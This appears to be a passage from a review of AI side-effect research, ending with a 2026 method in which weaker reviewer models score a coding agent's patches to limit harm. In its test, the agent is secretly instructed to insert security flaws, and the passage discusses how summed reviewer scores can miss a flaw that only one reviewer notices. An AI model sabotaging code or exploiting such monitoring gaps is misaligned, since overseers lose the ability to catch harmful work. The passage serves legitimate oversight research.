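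A designer has to choose how much weight the robot gives to others, but the choice may not need to be precise. In their 2021 preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had two agents share a workshop with only one key. If the first agent ignores the second, it leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it whenever the weight is above 1/90. If the weight is above 1, the first agent also lets the second use the key first, which lowers its own score by another 8 points and raises the second's by 8. Any weight above 1/90 therefore gives the same total of −58.

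### Side effects on beliefs

The Toronto group later applied the same method to epistemic side effects, which are unintended changes in what people know or believe. In their 2022 workshop paper, Klassen and colleagues point out that even a true belief can be harmful, for example if it spoils a surprise party.

A person who cannot see everything will act on what they have observed. The robot's extra reward for finishing in state *s′* is therefore

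$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\; \mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}\big[V(h, s')\big]$$

where *h* is what the person has seen and *V*(*h*, *s′*) is how well the person will do, given those observations and the real state of the room. The other symbols are as in the kitchen method, with γ the discount factor, α₂ the weight on other people and *P* the probabilities of the possible value functions.

The researchers compared a robot using this reward with one that considered nobody else and one that assumed the person could see everything. The table shows what each robot's behaviour cost the person:

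| Situation | Considers nobody else | Assumes the person sees everything | Considers what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person looks for dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Person looks for utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person checks only one cupboard | never succeeds | 0 | 0 |
| Robot could knock over a wet-floor sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Robot could leave a cupboard of expired food open | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the fourth case, a robot that assumes the person can see the wet floor has no reason to protect the sign.

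Epistemic side effects seem relevant to language models, which affect the world largely through what people read and believe. Existential-risk researchers had a chance to see the paper, which was presented at the ML Safety Workshop, cited research on language models that give false information, and discussed existential risk in an appendix. But the method was far from ready for use on language models. Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible strategies by hand. The robot avoids causing a false belief only if the belief makes the person do worse, so it has no direct reason to avoid deception that doesn't harm the person.

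### What the planners left out

Krakovna's and Turner's groups spent much of their effort on interference and offsetting, while planning researchers mostly set up their problems so that neither arose. But interference did appear in one Toronto experiment, in which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe three agents that want to reach an exit. The shortest path crosses the second agent's garden, and the second agent loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the first agent gives the second a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. At a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to walk around too, because a single trespass by the third agent would count as a loss of 200. Leaving aside the third agent's extra steps, the first agent does better by building the fence at any weight above 50/20, or 2.5.

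The researchers present the fence as what an agent does when it cares a lot about the garden's owner. By Krakovna's definition it is interference, because the first agent prevents something that would have happened anyway and that its task does not require it to prevent. If the result were compared with what happens when the first agent does nothing, that agent would earn nothing by stopping the third agent, which would have crossed the garden in that case too.

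The Toronto planning researchers knew of this remedy but only partly used it. They cited it, used the starting state as a simple version of it elsewhere in the paper, and left more elaborate versions to future work. In the preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also noted that the simple version was incomplete, because an agent might still do harm and then just enough good to make up for it.

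### Methods that had not scaled

Arguably, neither group lost much by working separately before about 2022, because most of the methods worked only on small problems. If the groups had shared everything, they would probably have gained little beyond better robots in simulated kitchens. The exact future-tasks method ran out of memory with three boxes. Zhang and colleagues tested their questions on grids of 36 squares, Saisubramanian's group used grids of 225, and Klassen's program slowed down sharply when the researchers added irrelevant objects. The main exception was AUP in SafeLife, where the agent had no list of features for the planning methods to use.

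This applies less to the underlying ideas. An idea can fail to scale because one step takes too much computation, then become useful when someone finds a substitute that takes less. AUP, for example, requires the agent to work out how well it could achieve each of a set of other goals, which is impractical for a language-model agent that writes software.

### AUP for language-model agents

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), William Overman and Mohsen Bayati replaced those calculations with scores from reviewers. The reviewers can be smaller language models. An agent proposes several actions, including a cautious default such as doing nothing or handing the decision to a person. Each reviewer *i* gives each action *a* in state *s* a score *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), and the penalty is

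$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\, q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\, \big|$$

where *a*₀ is the default. This is AUP's penalty with scores in place of the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The system then picks the action with the highest value of *U* − λΔ, where *U* is how useful the agent thinks the action is and λ is the weight on the penalty. Like the original, the penalty uses absolute differences, so it also counts against an action that reviewers consider safer than the default.

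Turner's group had suggested starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent did something useful. Overman and Bayati adjust it automatically after each action:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The loss ℓ is 1 if the action turned out to be harmful and 0 if not, α is the rate of harm the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore offset one harmful one, which keeps the rate of harm near one in 20.

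They also proved a limit on the average loss after *n* actions:

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

Here λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is the weight at which the system always chooses the default. If λ̄ were 3 and λ started at 0, the second term would be 11/*n*, or about 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions. The guarantee holds even if the situations are chosen to be as difficult as possible, but it assumes that the default is harmless and that someone finds out whether each action did harm.

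For the main test, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in its most thorough patch. Ten weaker models reviewed each patch, and each saw only four other files from the project.

| Setting | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
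| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but it could make the agent perform much worse. With a 5% target, the agent solved about half as many problems as it did without oversight. In a text-based game, a 15% target cut ethical violations from 21.5% of actions to 12.7% without reducing the agent's reward. In another game, a 10% target cut them from 30% to 8.2% but reduced the reward by about a quarter.

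Overman and Bayati also compared their method with ordinary AUP on a grid where wildlife is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In sample runs of 70 steps, their agent did less harm than AUP in summer, 61 units against 88. In winter it did more, 55 against 19, because it became less cautious and explored almost twice as many squares. They consider this the right trade-off. But their agent did slightly more harm in total, 116 units against 107, so whether it is better than AUP depends on how much the exploration is worth.

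The paper cites Armstrong and Levinstein, both of Turner's AUP papers and both of Krakovna's methods, but none of the planning strand's side-effect papers. Although one paper can't show what researchers working on language-model agents generally read, it lets us check what the planning papers could have added.

Slack has the user limit the loss in task performance, whereas Overman and Bayati have the user limit the rate of harm. Slack would probably have added little to the coding test. A user willing to lose at most a third of the solved problems would need Overman and Bayati's 25% target, at which 21% of the chosen patches had a security flaw. That rate is far too high for security flaws, though slack might suit milder faults such as untidy code.

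The Michigan group's research on choosing questions looks more useful. In a simpler coding test whose default was to defer, the system deferred to a person in about two thirds of cases at a 5% target. A well-chosen question about each case would help that person, but the 2026 method does not choose questions. The Michigan rules would need a list of features to ask about, such as which files the agent may change, and nobody has shown that such a list would capture the flaws that matter.

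The Toronto group's research comes closest to meeting Swanson's test. In 2022, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replaced an agent's own future abilities with other agents' evaluations, much as the 2026 paper replaced them with reviewers' scores. They also tried different ways of combining the evaluations, including adding them up, weighted by probability, and using only the worst.

The 2026 method adds up the reviewers' scores, so ten slight doubts can outweigh one serious objection. If ten reviewers each score a patch 0.1 below the default, the penalty is 1.0. If nine see no difference and one scores it 0.8 lower, the penalty is 0.8. This could matter because each reviewer sees so little of the project. Suppose a flaw is obvious only to someone who has seen one particular file out of 400, so that each reviewer has a 1% chance of noticing it. If any of the ten reviewers notices the flaw,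 there is about a 96% chance that only one does.

A penalty based on the most worried reviewer would give that objection full weight. But a single careless reviewer could then block a good patch, so this penalty would also produce more false alarms and might be worse overall. Overman and Bayati saved the reviewers' scores and the test results for every patch, so they could compare the two rules without rerunning the agents.
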